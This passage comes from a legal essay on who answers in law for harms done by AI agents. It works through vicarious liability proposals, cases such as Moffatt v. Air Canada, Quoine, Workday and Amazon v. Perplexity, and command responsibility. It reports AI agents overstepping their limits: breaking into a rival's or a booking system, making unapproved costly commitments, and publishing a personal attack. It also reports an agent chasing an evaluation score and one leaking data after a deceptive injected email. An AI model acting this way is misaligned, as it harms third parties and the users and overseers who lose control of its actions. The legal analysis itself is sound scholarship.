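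Gervais and Nay, however, argue that courts always infer intent from conduct, and that they attribute it even to corporations, which have no minds, according to the law firm Jones Walker's summary of their article. On this view, a court could find that the agent in Case B intended to enter the rival's system because it took a series of steps toward doing so. This matters to the rival because computer intrusion usually requires knowledge or intent. If a court may ask only whether the agent took reasonable care, the rival is left with a negligence claim, which limits recovery for financial loss.

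The most ambitious answer is to impose duties on the agents themselves. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", which can owe duties without holding rights. They point out that the law already separates duties from rights, because young children have rights but few duties. They acknowledge that slavery is a terrible precedent for duties without rights, and they reject it as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines the proposal critically but finds an existing analogue in Spanish law for legal actors without full personhood.

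O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of a knife to answer the objection that software is only a tool. We blame the stabber, not the knife, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

O'Keefe and colleagues offer several standards for judging an agent's conduct. A court could find a violation if a reasonable person with the agent's information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harm. This is stricter than Diamantis's comparison with a human employee, because the imagined person can read a contract in a second and remember every page. When a law requires knowledge or intent, a court could infer them from the agent's instructions, its training, the information in its input or the reasoning it wrote down before acting. Because that written reasoning can be inaccurate,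 O'Keefe and colleagues caution that a record with no guilty thought in it proves little. A legislature could also write separate offenses, without a mental element, for AI agents.

Since nobody can fine or imprison the agent, its duty would mainly serve to define the wrong for which the deployer answers. The fiction can define that wrong with much less change to the law. But O'Keefe argues that the fiction fails for rules written only for AI. If a statute required AI agents to announce that they are software, no human could break it, so a court could not ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken it. This is a fair reason to create duties for agents in the long run, but the existing law on human conduct is enough for a spoiled load or a stolen price list.

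In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang would instead use the agent's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care and its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, then trace both to the people who made those design choices. This avoids asking whether software can commit a wrong, but it gives up the main benefit of vicarious liability, since the victim must again find a human at fault.

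### Frolics and characteristic risks

Even if an AI agent can commit something like a tort, the employer is liable only for torts within the scope of employment. English judges developed the basic distinction in cases about servants with horses and carts. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), the judge said that a master is liable if the servant makes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the servant is on "a frolic of his own". For example, a driver who leaves the route to buy a coffee is on a detour, while one who drives to another city to see a friend is on a frolic.

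The modern American test depends largely on the employee's purpose. Under the Restatement, an act is outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. An employer can therefore be liable for deliberate wrongs. A nightclub may have to pay if its bouncer beats a customer to keep order, but probably not if the beating is over a private debt.

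Lior argues that an AI agent can never leave the scope of its employment because, unlike a human employee, it doesn't go home in the evening or have interests that may conflict with the employer's, and exists only to serve. The danger is what Lior calls "excessive loyalty", when the agent does something bizarre or extreme to complete its task. Lior quotes an observer who asked humanoid robots to touch their left ear with their right hand and saw most of them try to reach it through the head.

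Case B fits this description well, because copying a rival's rates is an extreme way of cutting costs. Other incidents since 2020 fit it less well. For example, the cybersecurity agent in Hilbert's example was trying to get a better evaluation score, which served nobody's business. We could say that the agent was pursuing its own aim or a distorted version of the aim it had been given. The result of the purpose test depends on which description is right, and there may be no fact about the software that settles this.

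*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) offers a test that does not depend on motive. A Coast Guard ship was in a floating drydock in Brooklyn when one of its sailors came back drunk from shore leave. For no apparent reason, he turned wheels on the drydock wall, opening valves that flooded the tanks. The ship slid off its supports and the drydock partly sank. The government argued that the sailor had not been trying to serve the Coast Guard, and under a strict purpose test it would have won.

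The appeals court held the government liable anyway. Judge Henry Friendly reasoned that an enterprise cannot fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents that are characteristic of its activities. Keeping a crew on a ship in drydock means that sailors will cross the dock at all hours, sometimes drunk, and may do damage on the way. The government could be liable without having been careless or having foreseen this particular act. It would not have been liable, he added, if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because that risk did not come from the ship's presence in the dock.

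The UK Supreme Court gave more weight to motive in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020). An internal auditor at the supermarket chain had a grudge over a disciplinary warning. The company gave him its payroll data to pass on to its external auditors. He kept a copy and later posted the personal details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. Thousands of them sued the company, and two lower courts held it vicariously liable. The Supreme Court reversed. English law asks whether the wrong was so closely connected with the employee's authorized work that it was fair to treat it as part of that work. The court found that an employee pursuing a personal vendetta was not furthering his employer's business, even though his job had given him the data.

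An AI agent's leak could look much the same, but the agent has nothing like the auditor's grudge. If English courts extended vicarious liability to software, they would therefore have little reason to place its acts outside the scope of employment, unless perhaps an outsider had taken control of it. American courts that follow the Restatement would reach a similar result whenever they could connect the act to the deployer's goal.

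*Bushey* seems the better guide for AI agents, because a court can assess the risks of using them without deciding what any agent wanted. The parties can still argue over how to describe the activity. Computer intrusion is increasingly a characteristic risk of giving an AI agent a goal, web access and tools for running code, though it is hardly one of arranging freight. Friendly considered the ship and crew that the Coast Guard had brought into the drydock, not the general business of guarding coasts. By the same reasoning, a court should consider the agent the broker chose to use.

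### An agent on a frolic

*Acting with AI* (Yao, June 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same doctrine. It treats the user as the principal but releases the user from vicarious liability in most of the cases that matter. The framework borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explained joint action through plans that fit together. It sorts human use of AI into three kinds according to how the user's and the AI's plans relate.

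- In *pure tool use*, the person controls each step, as with a calculator. Ordinary product liability applies if the tool is defective.
- In *collaborative planning*, one side directs and the other carries out. Usually the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means.
- In *autonomous drift*, the agent replaces the goal with another one, or acts in ways that no longer connect to anything the person asked for.

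A court would classify the harmful step by reading the interaction log. It would look for a goal set by a human, a chain of subgoals or actions linking that goal to the harmful step, and permission for the step. It would also check whether the agent had crossed a high-risk boundary without asking for confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or affecting third parties.

One of Yao's examples is a *New York Times* report from March 2026. A man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao classifies this as collaborative planning, because the sponsorship was a means to the goal the man had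 set. The man did not choose it, so Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor and would not hold him automatically liable. The company that let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step might be liable instead.

The user is not liable at all for autonomous drift. Yao calls it a "computational frolic" and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design, because the developer built a system that could abandon the user's plan without checking. The example is a companion chatbot that starts, unprompted, to encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm. A single incident can also pass through several stages. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about the work. Yao treats that delegation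 as collaborative planning, writing the attack as closer to drift, and publishing it as a failure to require the operator's approval.

Yao proposes replacing the employee's negligence with a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which examines the design of the system. A reasonable agent would ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, disclose how certain it is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can alter without detection. A court can verify most of this without expertise in machine learning. Yao would count missing records against whoever controlled them, which should help victims who could not otherwise prove what happened.

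The use of employment law is less convincing. The frolic rule releases an employer when an employee goes off on business of his own, but the employee remains liable. Software that drifts has no business of its own and cannot be sued. The contractor comparison has the same weakness, and it also rewards deployers for supervising less. A broker who gives the agent a vague goal and never checks on it has less control over its means than one who supervises it closely, and so can argue more strongly that he was only a client. Yao reduces this problem by assigning a share of the fault to users who knowingly grant blanket authority, but the victim must then once again prove that the user was careless.

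### The three cases under each proposal

The table assumes that a court adopted each proposal in full. It covers only vicarious liability and the substitutes proposed for it, so the broker could still be liable for its own negligence or for breach of contract.

| Version | Case A: spoiled load | Case B: intrusion | Case C: leaked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Broker not vicariously liable | Broker not vicariously liable | Broker not vicariously liable |
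| Lior (2020) | Broker pays, however careful the agent was | Broker pays | Developer probably pays |
| Diamantis (2022) | Broker pays if a competent clerk would have read the contract correctly | Broker pays, as it would for a clerk who broke in for the firm's benefit | Broker pays if a careful clerk would have seen through the message |
| Ayres and Balkin | Broker pays if the agent fell short of reasonable care | Same test, but financial loss may defeat the claim | Broker pays if the agent fell short of reasonable care |
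| O'Keefe and colleagues | Broker pays if a reasonable person with the agent's abilities would have expected the loss | Broker pays if the court can infer that the agent knew it lacked permission | Broker pays if a reasonable person with the agent's abilities would have seen through the message |
| Yao | Whoever gave the agent unchecked power to cancel loads may pay | Whoever gave the agent unchecked access may pay | Developer pays if nothing links the leak to the broker's goal |

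The proposals rarely disagree in Case A, and the customer may not need any of them if the contract already makes the broker responsible for the load. They disagree when the clause was so badly drafted that a competent clerk might have misread it too. Diamantis would then excuse the broker, as the law would if a clerk had made the mistake, but Lior would hold the broker liable.

Vicarious liability would make the greatest difference in Case B, where an ordinary negligence claim may well fail. If a court treated the agent as an employee, the rival could rely on the law against intrusion, which protects strangers. The break-in also fell within the scope of employment on most tests, because its purpose was to cut the broker's costs. But the claim can succeed only if the court attributes knowledge or intent to the agent, as Gervais and Nay or O'Keefe and colleagues would. O'Keefe and colleagues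 also suggest that a legislature could avoid this problem by allowing negligence claims for purely financial loss when an AI agent caused it by acting criminally or otherwise unlawfully.

Yao's result in Case B depends on the broker's role. As a user who set a goal, the broker would not be automatically liable for how the agent pursued it. But the broker also gave the agent web access and tools. If Yao counts that as building the agent's unconstrained powers, the broker is liable for its own choices, much as it would be in negligence.

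In Case C, Lior's rule probably spares the broker, though it is the strictest rule in the other two cases. When someone hacks an AI system and controls it remotely, Lior treats the hacker as its temporary principal. Because hackers are hard to find, Lior would next hold the designer, programmer or manufacturer liable, rather than the owner or operator, who can do little to prevent hacking. That reasoning fits a remote takeover better than a deceptive email, because the broker could have denied access to customer data to an agent that reads strangers' messages.

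The comparison with a human employee works better here, and it can favor the victims, because some messages that fool an AI agent would not fool a person. If a stranger emailed a clerk and told him to disregard his employer's instructions and forward the customer list, the clerk would delete the email. An agent that obeyed would have fallen below the human standard, and the broker would be liable. But a forged request from a customer's real address, with the right order number, might deceive even the most careful clerk. A human employee deceived this way would have committed no tort, so there would be none to attribute to the agent, and the customers whose data leaked would have no vicarious claim against the broker.

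## What courts and tribunals have decided about automated acts

Courts have rarely needed to decide whether software can be an employee, because when a company's website or trading program causes a loss, judges usually treat the program's act as the company's own. We can call this direct attribution. In the same way, a shop that puts the wrong price on a shelf has itself misled its customers. Direct attribution avoids the main obstacle to respondeat superior, which is the need to show that the software itself committed a wrong. The victim must still prove the other elements of the claim, which may include carelessness or intent.

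### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested he could buy a ticket at the regular price and claim the reduction after the trip. DWW's *BC Tribunal finds Air Canada liable for inaccurate advice* recounts that the chatbot also linked to a page on the same website that contradicted this advice. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims.

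In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024). It held that the chatbot was simply part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. "Separate legal entity" is therefore the tribunal's paraphrase, although later accounts often attribute the phrase to Air Canada. California's AB 316 now bars a similar argument.

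The tribunal based its award on negligent misrepresentation, or carelessly giving false information to someone who relies on it and loses money. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the tribunal found a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reliance and loss. The airline itself owed the duty and was negligent. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that the damages were 650.88 Canadian dollars.

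The tribunal barely discussed what reasonable care would have involved. Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal in effect inferred carelessness from the wrong answer. Courts sometimes draw this kind of inference about machines. Lior told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the circumstances without examining the underlying data. The inference is weaker for an airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* did not decide whether that airline would have to pay.

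The decision also has little authority. It binds no other court, and Hedley (2024), in a message about the case, called it a low-level decision that analyzed the problem rather superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier cases on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, and it is probably why the result has attracted so little criticism, since the chatbot was there only to answer questions about fares.

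### Google's AI summaries

A Munich court went further than the Canadian tribunal in a ruling of May 28, 2026. Google places an "AI Overview", a summary written by its AI, above its ordinary search results. According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, searches that included words such as "scam" produced a summary stating that a publishing house and its subsidiary were "known for dubious business practices". The court ordered Google to stop making the false claims.

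A search engine in Germany is normally responsible for other people's pages only after someone has alerted it to an obvious violation. A German court declined to apply this rule to Google's AI summaries. According to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), the court held that a summary does more than display or link to results and is distinct content attributable to Google. Google argued that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

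Schneier defends the result by comparing Google to a company that hires human writers, which would be liable for their mistakes. That is an argument from vicarious liability, which the court did not need because it treated the summary as Google's own statement, not as something written on Google's behalf. ASIS International reports that the court also refused to give AI statements the free-speech protection that a person's opinions may have, because an algorithm produces them. Google is therefore responsible for the summary as its own content but cannot defend it as its own opinion. The two holdings are compatible if responsibility depends on who runs the system and free-speech protection depends on whether a person holds the view, but Google will probably contest this on appeal.

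The court attributed the summary so directly to Google largely because the remedy was an injunction. A German court can order a defendant to stop unlawful conduct without finding fault, so it did not matter how carefully Google had built the feature. Damages normally require intent or negligence, and an interim injunction does not decide whether they are owed. The ruling is also not final. A better test may be the pending Ontario lawsuit by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is seeking money after a Google summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

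### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Some legal rules depend on what a party knew, and attributing an automated act directly to a party does not establish what that party knew. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set its own prices from market data. B2C2's programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for use when the program lacked enough data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

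In April 2017, Quoine failed to update part of its software, and most of the orders on its exchange disappeared. The exchange then automatically closed the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying ether for them at whatever price was available. The only significant offer came from B2C2, at its fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for roughly 3,090 bitcoin, some 250 times the market rate, before anyone noticed. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

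Quoine argued that the trades were void for unilateral mistake, a doctrine under which a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about something fundamental and the other side knew it. Two programs with no knowledge of their own had made these contracts, so the majority looked at the programmer's knowledge. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains the majority's reasoning that a program of this kind generally does only what its programmer set it up to do. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* gives the test as whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and acted to take advantage of that. B2C2's programmer had chosen the price as a safeguard and had not foreseen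 that only a mistaken trader would accept it. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four judges upheld Quoine's liability. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have considered what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades.

The majority considered what the programmer knew from the time of programming until the contract was formed, whereas the trial judge had considered only what he knew at the time of programming. This difference matters more for systems that run for weeks without supervision. If B2C2's programmer had seen the abnormal price and left the program running, the company could not have relied on his not knowing about it when he wrote the program.

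The reasoning depends on the program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The trial judge compared such programs to a kitchen blender and expected the law to develop for machines that could be said to have a mind of their own. The article *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses this gap, concentrating on non-deterministic systems that run without a human in the loop.

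Suppose the freight broker's agent recognizes that a trucking company's website is mistakenly quoting $30 for a $3,000 trip, and books a hundred trips. If a clerk had done this, the trucking company could rely on the clerk's knowledge. Under *Quoine*, the broker might keep the windfall, because neither it nor the agent's programmer knew of the error. Replacing a person with software would then improve the broker's legal position, which Diamantis and others want to prevent. Mance's approach would avoid this, because a reasonable trader would have seen that $30 was a mistake. A court could also rely on the agent's log, if it records that the agent recognized the error.

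### Contracts made by electronic agents

In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 settled that a computer program can make a contract. The Act covers "electronic agents", which include any computer program used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing each step. AI agents appear to fit that definition. Nobody can deny a contract legal effect "solely because" an electronic agent helped to make it, as the law firm Baker McKenzie quotes the text, provided the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define when an action is attributable, which leaves courts to decide.

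Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms.

Courts will probably look for the missing test in the law of authority. A person (the principal) is bound by acts they authorized, expressly or by implication, and, under the rule of apparent authority, by acts they led the other side to believe they had authorized. In Yao's Davos example, a man's agent agreed to an expensive sponsorship without asking him. If American law had governed that deal, he could not have avoided the contract merely because software made it. He could have argued that asking for a speaking slot did not authorize a purchase of that size. The organizers would have replied that he gave the agent the means to write to them in his name. They could not have relied only on the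 agent's own assurances, because apparent authority has to come from something the principal did.

The E-SIGN Act can hold the broker to a contract its agent made, but it does not apply to torts, so it does not help a stranger whom the agent injured.

### A software company as the employer's agent

The best-known American case against the maker of an AI system is a discrimination suit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), every application failed, often within minutes and frequently before anyone at the employer had looked at it. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers.

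Federal discrimination statutes apply to employers and define the term to include an employer's agents. The EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces these statutes, argued in a brief that Workday might be covered as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent. In July 2024 a federal judge in California rejected the employment agency theory because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates, but she accepted the agent theory. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she did so because employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates.

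The "agent" in this ruling is Workday, the company, not its software, so the ruling does not weaken the rule that an agent must be a person. Mobley wants to hold Workday liable for what it did itself when it used the software to take over part of the hiring process, so this is not vicarious liability.

His main theory is disparate impact, under which a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody meant it to. Because he doesn't have to show that a model had a discriminatory motive, this theory avoids the question of knowledge that troubled the court in *Quoine*. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* lists surviving claims based on race, sex, disability and age.

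The case is still at an early stage. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty. Mobley filed a third amended complaint in March 2026, and Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that the judge refused in June to dismiss the claims. FMG Law adds that she let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software may rely on indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. In these rulings the judge assumed that Mobley's allegations were true. No court has found that the software discriminated or that Workday was the employers' agent.

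Delegation is the useful idea for other AI agents. If the freight broker's developer runs the AI agent as a service and handles bookings on the broker's behalf, the developer may be the broker's agent in the traditional legal sense. The developer is a legal person, so it can commit a tort. But the discrimination statutes expressly extend liability to agents, and no comparable statute covers spoiled food, so the customer would have to show that the developer itself was careless.

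### Amazon v. Perplexity

The decision closest to Case B concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an AI assistant that can browse and buy things on a user's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself and broke the site's terms. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart.

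Amazon's users had given Perplexity's AI shopping assistant access to their accounts, and Amazon had objected. On March 9, 2026, the trial court held that Amazon's objection probably overrode the users' permission, and barred the assistant from the accounts. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused the order on March 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and set it aside on August 4.

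According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the appeals court asked who had entered Amazon's computers and did not decide whether permission passes from user to agent. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the court read that word to mean a person. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so the user was the one who had entered, with the assistant's help.

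*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical details the court relied on. The browser runs on the user's computer, where the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. This set the case apart from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, where the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The court also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges, and it applied the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in favor of the accused.

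The court wrote that it was not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose company communicates directly with the website. The ruling is also not a final judgment, because the court was only estimating Amazon's chance of success.

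Amazon asked for a rehearing, and a software trade group supported the request, arguing that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court denied the request on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

On September 21, Amazon changed its approach and filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If the technical facts turn out to be different, the hacking claim could be revived. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, citing conditions of use that its customers had accepted.

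The appeals court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The contract theory moves the risk toward users, although a shopper who breaks a website's terms by using an assistant at least chose the website. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks where the ruling leaves users if Perplexity is not the one accessing Amazon's site.

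### Extending the reasoning to the freight broker

Most of these systems did a narrow task. The chatbot answered questions, B2C2's program quoted prices and Workday's software sorted applications, so each company knew what kind of act to expect. Perplexity's assistant could do more, but in the disputed transactions it was shopping where its user had told it to. The freight broker's agent, by contrast, has an open-ended goal.

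These decisions can still be applied to Case A. The broker gave its agent the power to make and cancel bookings, so a cancellation is an act of the broker even if the agent chose which load to cancel. If the broker promised that the load would travel, canceling it broke the contract, and a contract claim does not normally require proof of carelessness. Outside contract, the customer would need to prove negligence, as Moffatt did, and could ask the court to infer it from an elementary misreading.

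The trucking company that received the cancellation could treat the message as the broker's and send its truck elsewhere. Under *Quoine*, the broker could not easily undo the cancellation as a mistake unless the trucking company knew or should have known about the error.

In Case B, the broker never sent its agent to the rival's computers. According to Axios, something similar happened in Australia, where a user asked an AI agent for a place in a fitness class that was already full. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software, which the user had not asked it to do, and removed another customer.

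A court that followed the Ninth Circuit might conclude that the agent was a tool and that the broker had entered the rival's system with it. The rival could then sue the broker, but the CFAA also requires that the defendant *intentionally* accessed a computer without authorization, and the broker did not know that the agent was there. Direct attribution treats the agent's act as the broker's, but it does not attribute to the broker whatever in the agent resembled an intention. The Ninth Circuit's concern about criminal charges against ordinary users suggests that judges would be reluctant to presume the missing intent.

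If the developer's own servers ran the agent and contacted the rival directly, one could instead argue that the developer entered the rival's system. That would distinguish *Perplexity* on the facts, but the developer did not know about the system either.

The rival's best remedies may be those that do not depend on the broker's state of mind when the agent broke in. Under the Munich court's approach, a judge who treated the intrusion as part of the broker's business activities could order the broker to stop, even if it had been careful. American trade secret law also applies to someone who uses a secret after learning that it was improperly obtained. A broker that keeps using the copied rates after the rival complains does so knowingly. Neither remedy would necessarily compensate the rival for damage the agent had already done.

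## Command responsibility in the war crimes tribunals

Treating the agent's break-in as the broker's own act does not supply the intent that the crime requires, so Case B still leaves a blame gap. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, international criminal law holds military commanders and other superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, even crimes they did not order. Judges developed the doctrine in trials after the Second World War, at the tribunals that the United Nations created in the 1990s for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and at the permanent International Criminal Court (ICC). All of these cases concerned human subordinates, and whether a machine could count as a subordinate depends on what the judges required.

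### General Yamashita

Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese Fourteenth Army Group in the Philippines from October 1944 until he surrendered in September 1945. During that time, Japanese troops killed, tortured and raped civilians and prisoners throughout the islands. Prosecutors alleged that the troops mistreated and killed more than 25,000 people in Batangas province alone.

A United States military commission tried Yamashita in Manila in the autumn of 1945. According to *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita*, a 1948 report by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, prosecutors charged him with disregarding his duty to control his troops, "permitting them to commit brutal atrocities". They did not charge him with ordering the atrocities.

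The defense hardly disputed the crimes. It argued that the American advance had prevented Yamashita from supervising his troops, that naval forces had disobeyed his order to leave Manila, and that neither he nor his staff had known of the massacres. The prosecutors replied that crimes on this scale must have come to his attention, and that if they had not, he had failed to find out. They called the case one of criminal negligence and compared Yamashita to someone who controls a "dangerous instrumentality", the legal term for a thing likely to injure people, and handles it without due care. On that theory, his guilt would hardly have depended on whether the soldiers themselves were guilty.

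The commission convicted Yamashita on December 7, 1945 and sentenced him to hang. Its president said it would be absurd to consider a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder, but that a commander may be criminally liable where such crimes are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to discover and control them. The commission found that Yamashita's troops had committed a series of atrocities, often under the supervision of officers. It also found that he had failed to provide the control the circumstances required, but it made no finding about what he knew.

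Lawyers have argued about this omission ever since. In a plea for clemency, Yamashita's counsel argued that the commission had convicted him of ordinary negligence, without any *mens rea*, and that a general should not hang because his army's customs left senior officers less well informed than American ones. The US Supreme Court upheld the commission's authority in February 1946 but did not review the evidence. Justice Rutledge, in a dissent that the United Nations War Crimes Commission reprinted, objected that the commission had not expressly found that Yamashita knew of the crimes. The army executed Yamashita later that month. In *World War II Trials*, the military lawyer Hays Parks blames the controversy partly on an "ill-worded opinion" by a court of laymen.

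The War Crimes Commission thought that crimes so widespread showed that Yamashita either knew of them or had failed in a duty to find out how his troops behaved. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY, 2001) later took a narrower view in its appeal judgment on the Čelebići prison camp. It reasoned that atrocities lasting so many months must have put Yamashita on notice, so he was guilty of ignoring warnings and not merely of being ignorant.

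The military commission that convicted General Yamashita in Manila did not identify any warning that had reached him, and the prosecutors had asked it to convict him even if none had. But the commission may have disbelieved his claim that he did not know of the crimes. The case is therefore equally poor authority for punishing a commander who honestly knew nothing and for requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge.

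### Effective control

Treaties and statutes have since given the doctrine a more precise form, beginning with a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, finds that the definitions differ slightly but share three elements:

- a superior–subordinate relationship between the accused and the person who committed the crime;
- the superior's knowledge, or constructive knowledge, that the subordinate was about to commit the crime or had done so (constructive knowledge means that the law treats someone as knowing a fact because of what they could or should have found out);
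- the superior's failure to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the subordinate.

The Čelebići case illustrates the relationship between a superior and subordinates. In 1992, Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces held Serb detainees in a camp at Čelebići, in central Bosnia, where guards killed and tortured some of them. Zdravko Mucić ran the camp, but prosecutors had no document appointing him. He argued that he had no authority there in its first months.

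The ICTY held that command responsibility requires effective control, meaning the superior's material ability to prevent subordinates' crimes or to punish them afterward. A formal title is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish such control. The judges observed that armed groups in many modern conflicts form hastily, so a court that insisted on letters of appointment could not hold the people actually in charge responsible. A title creates a presumption of control, but the defense can rebut it.

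The judges therefore looked at what Mucić did. He classified detainees for release or further detention, arranged transfers and controlled the guards, and discipline was better when he was there. Even his acts of kindness toward detainees supported the conviction, because they showed that he had the power to help them.

Prosecutors had also appealed against the acquittal of Zejnil Delalić, who dealt with the camp on behalf of several authorities. They argued that forms of influence could make someone a superior. The judges upheld the acquittal, holding that even substantial influence falls short if the person cannot actually prevent or punish crimes. *Effective control v. substantial influence*, from the IRMCT, which took over the ICTY's remaining work, reproduces the passage.

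Later courts have listed signs of effective control, none of which is decisive on its own. Spadaro quotes ten that the ICC's trial judges used in 2016, including the power to issue orders and have them obeyed, discipline or replace members of the force, send troops into combat or withdraw them, and control money, weapons and communications.

### Reason to know

Under the ICTY's statute, a superior is liable if he "knew or had reason to know" of the subordinate's crime. In the Čelebići appeal, prosecutors argued that this covered a commander who lacked information because he had seriously neglected his duty to obtain it. The judges disagreed because such a rule would come close to imposing liability for negligence, or even strict liability. They held that a superior has reason to know only if information available to him would have put him on notice.

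The information can be quite general. For example, the ICTY thought it might be enough for a commander to hear that some of his soldiers had a violent or unstable character, or had been drinking before a mission. The information does not have to come in a formal report, and the commander need not have read it. A commander with an unopened letter about beatings on his desk has reason to know about them.

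A commander who never set up a reporting system, and so received no letter, is in a better legal position. The judges accepted that this failure may be a disciplinary offense but held that it is not necessarily a crime. They limited this advantage by allowing courts to presume knowledge where a commander had the means to learn the truth and deliberately did not use them.

Because prosecutors must prove this mental element, the judges would not call superior responsibility vicarious liability, to the extent that the term suggests strict liability. A commander is not liable if he had no warning or responded properly to the warnings he had, whereas an employer is liable for an employee's tort even if the employer was careful.

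### A tea factory and the civilian superior

The doctrine began with armies, but courts applied similar reasoning to businessmen soon after the Second World War. One court held that the German industrialist Hermann Roechling had a duty to keep himself informed about the forced laborers in his plants, and noted that he could not have failed to notice their prisoners' uniforms when he inspected the works. Another told an SS officer who managed a business that used concentration camp prisoners that it was "his duty to know" what happened there. In the Čelebići appeal, the ICTY's judges did not treat either case as proof of a general duty to know, because both defendants had known or had been clearly warned.

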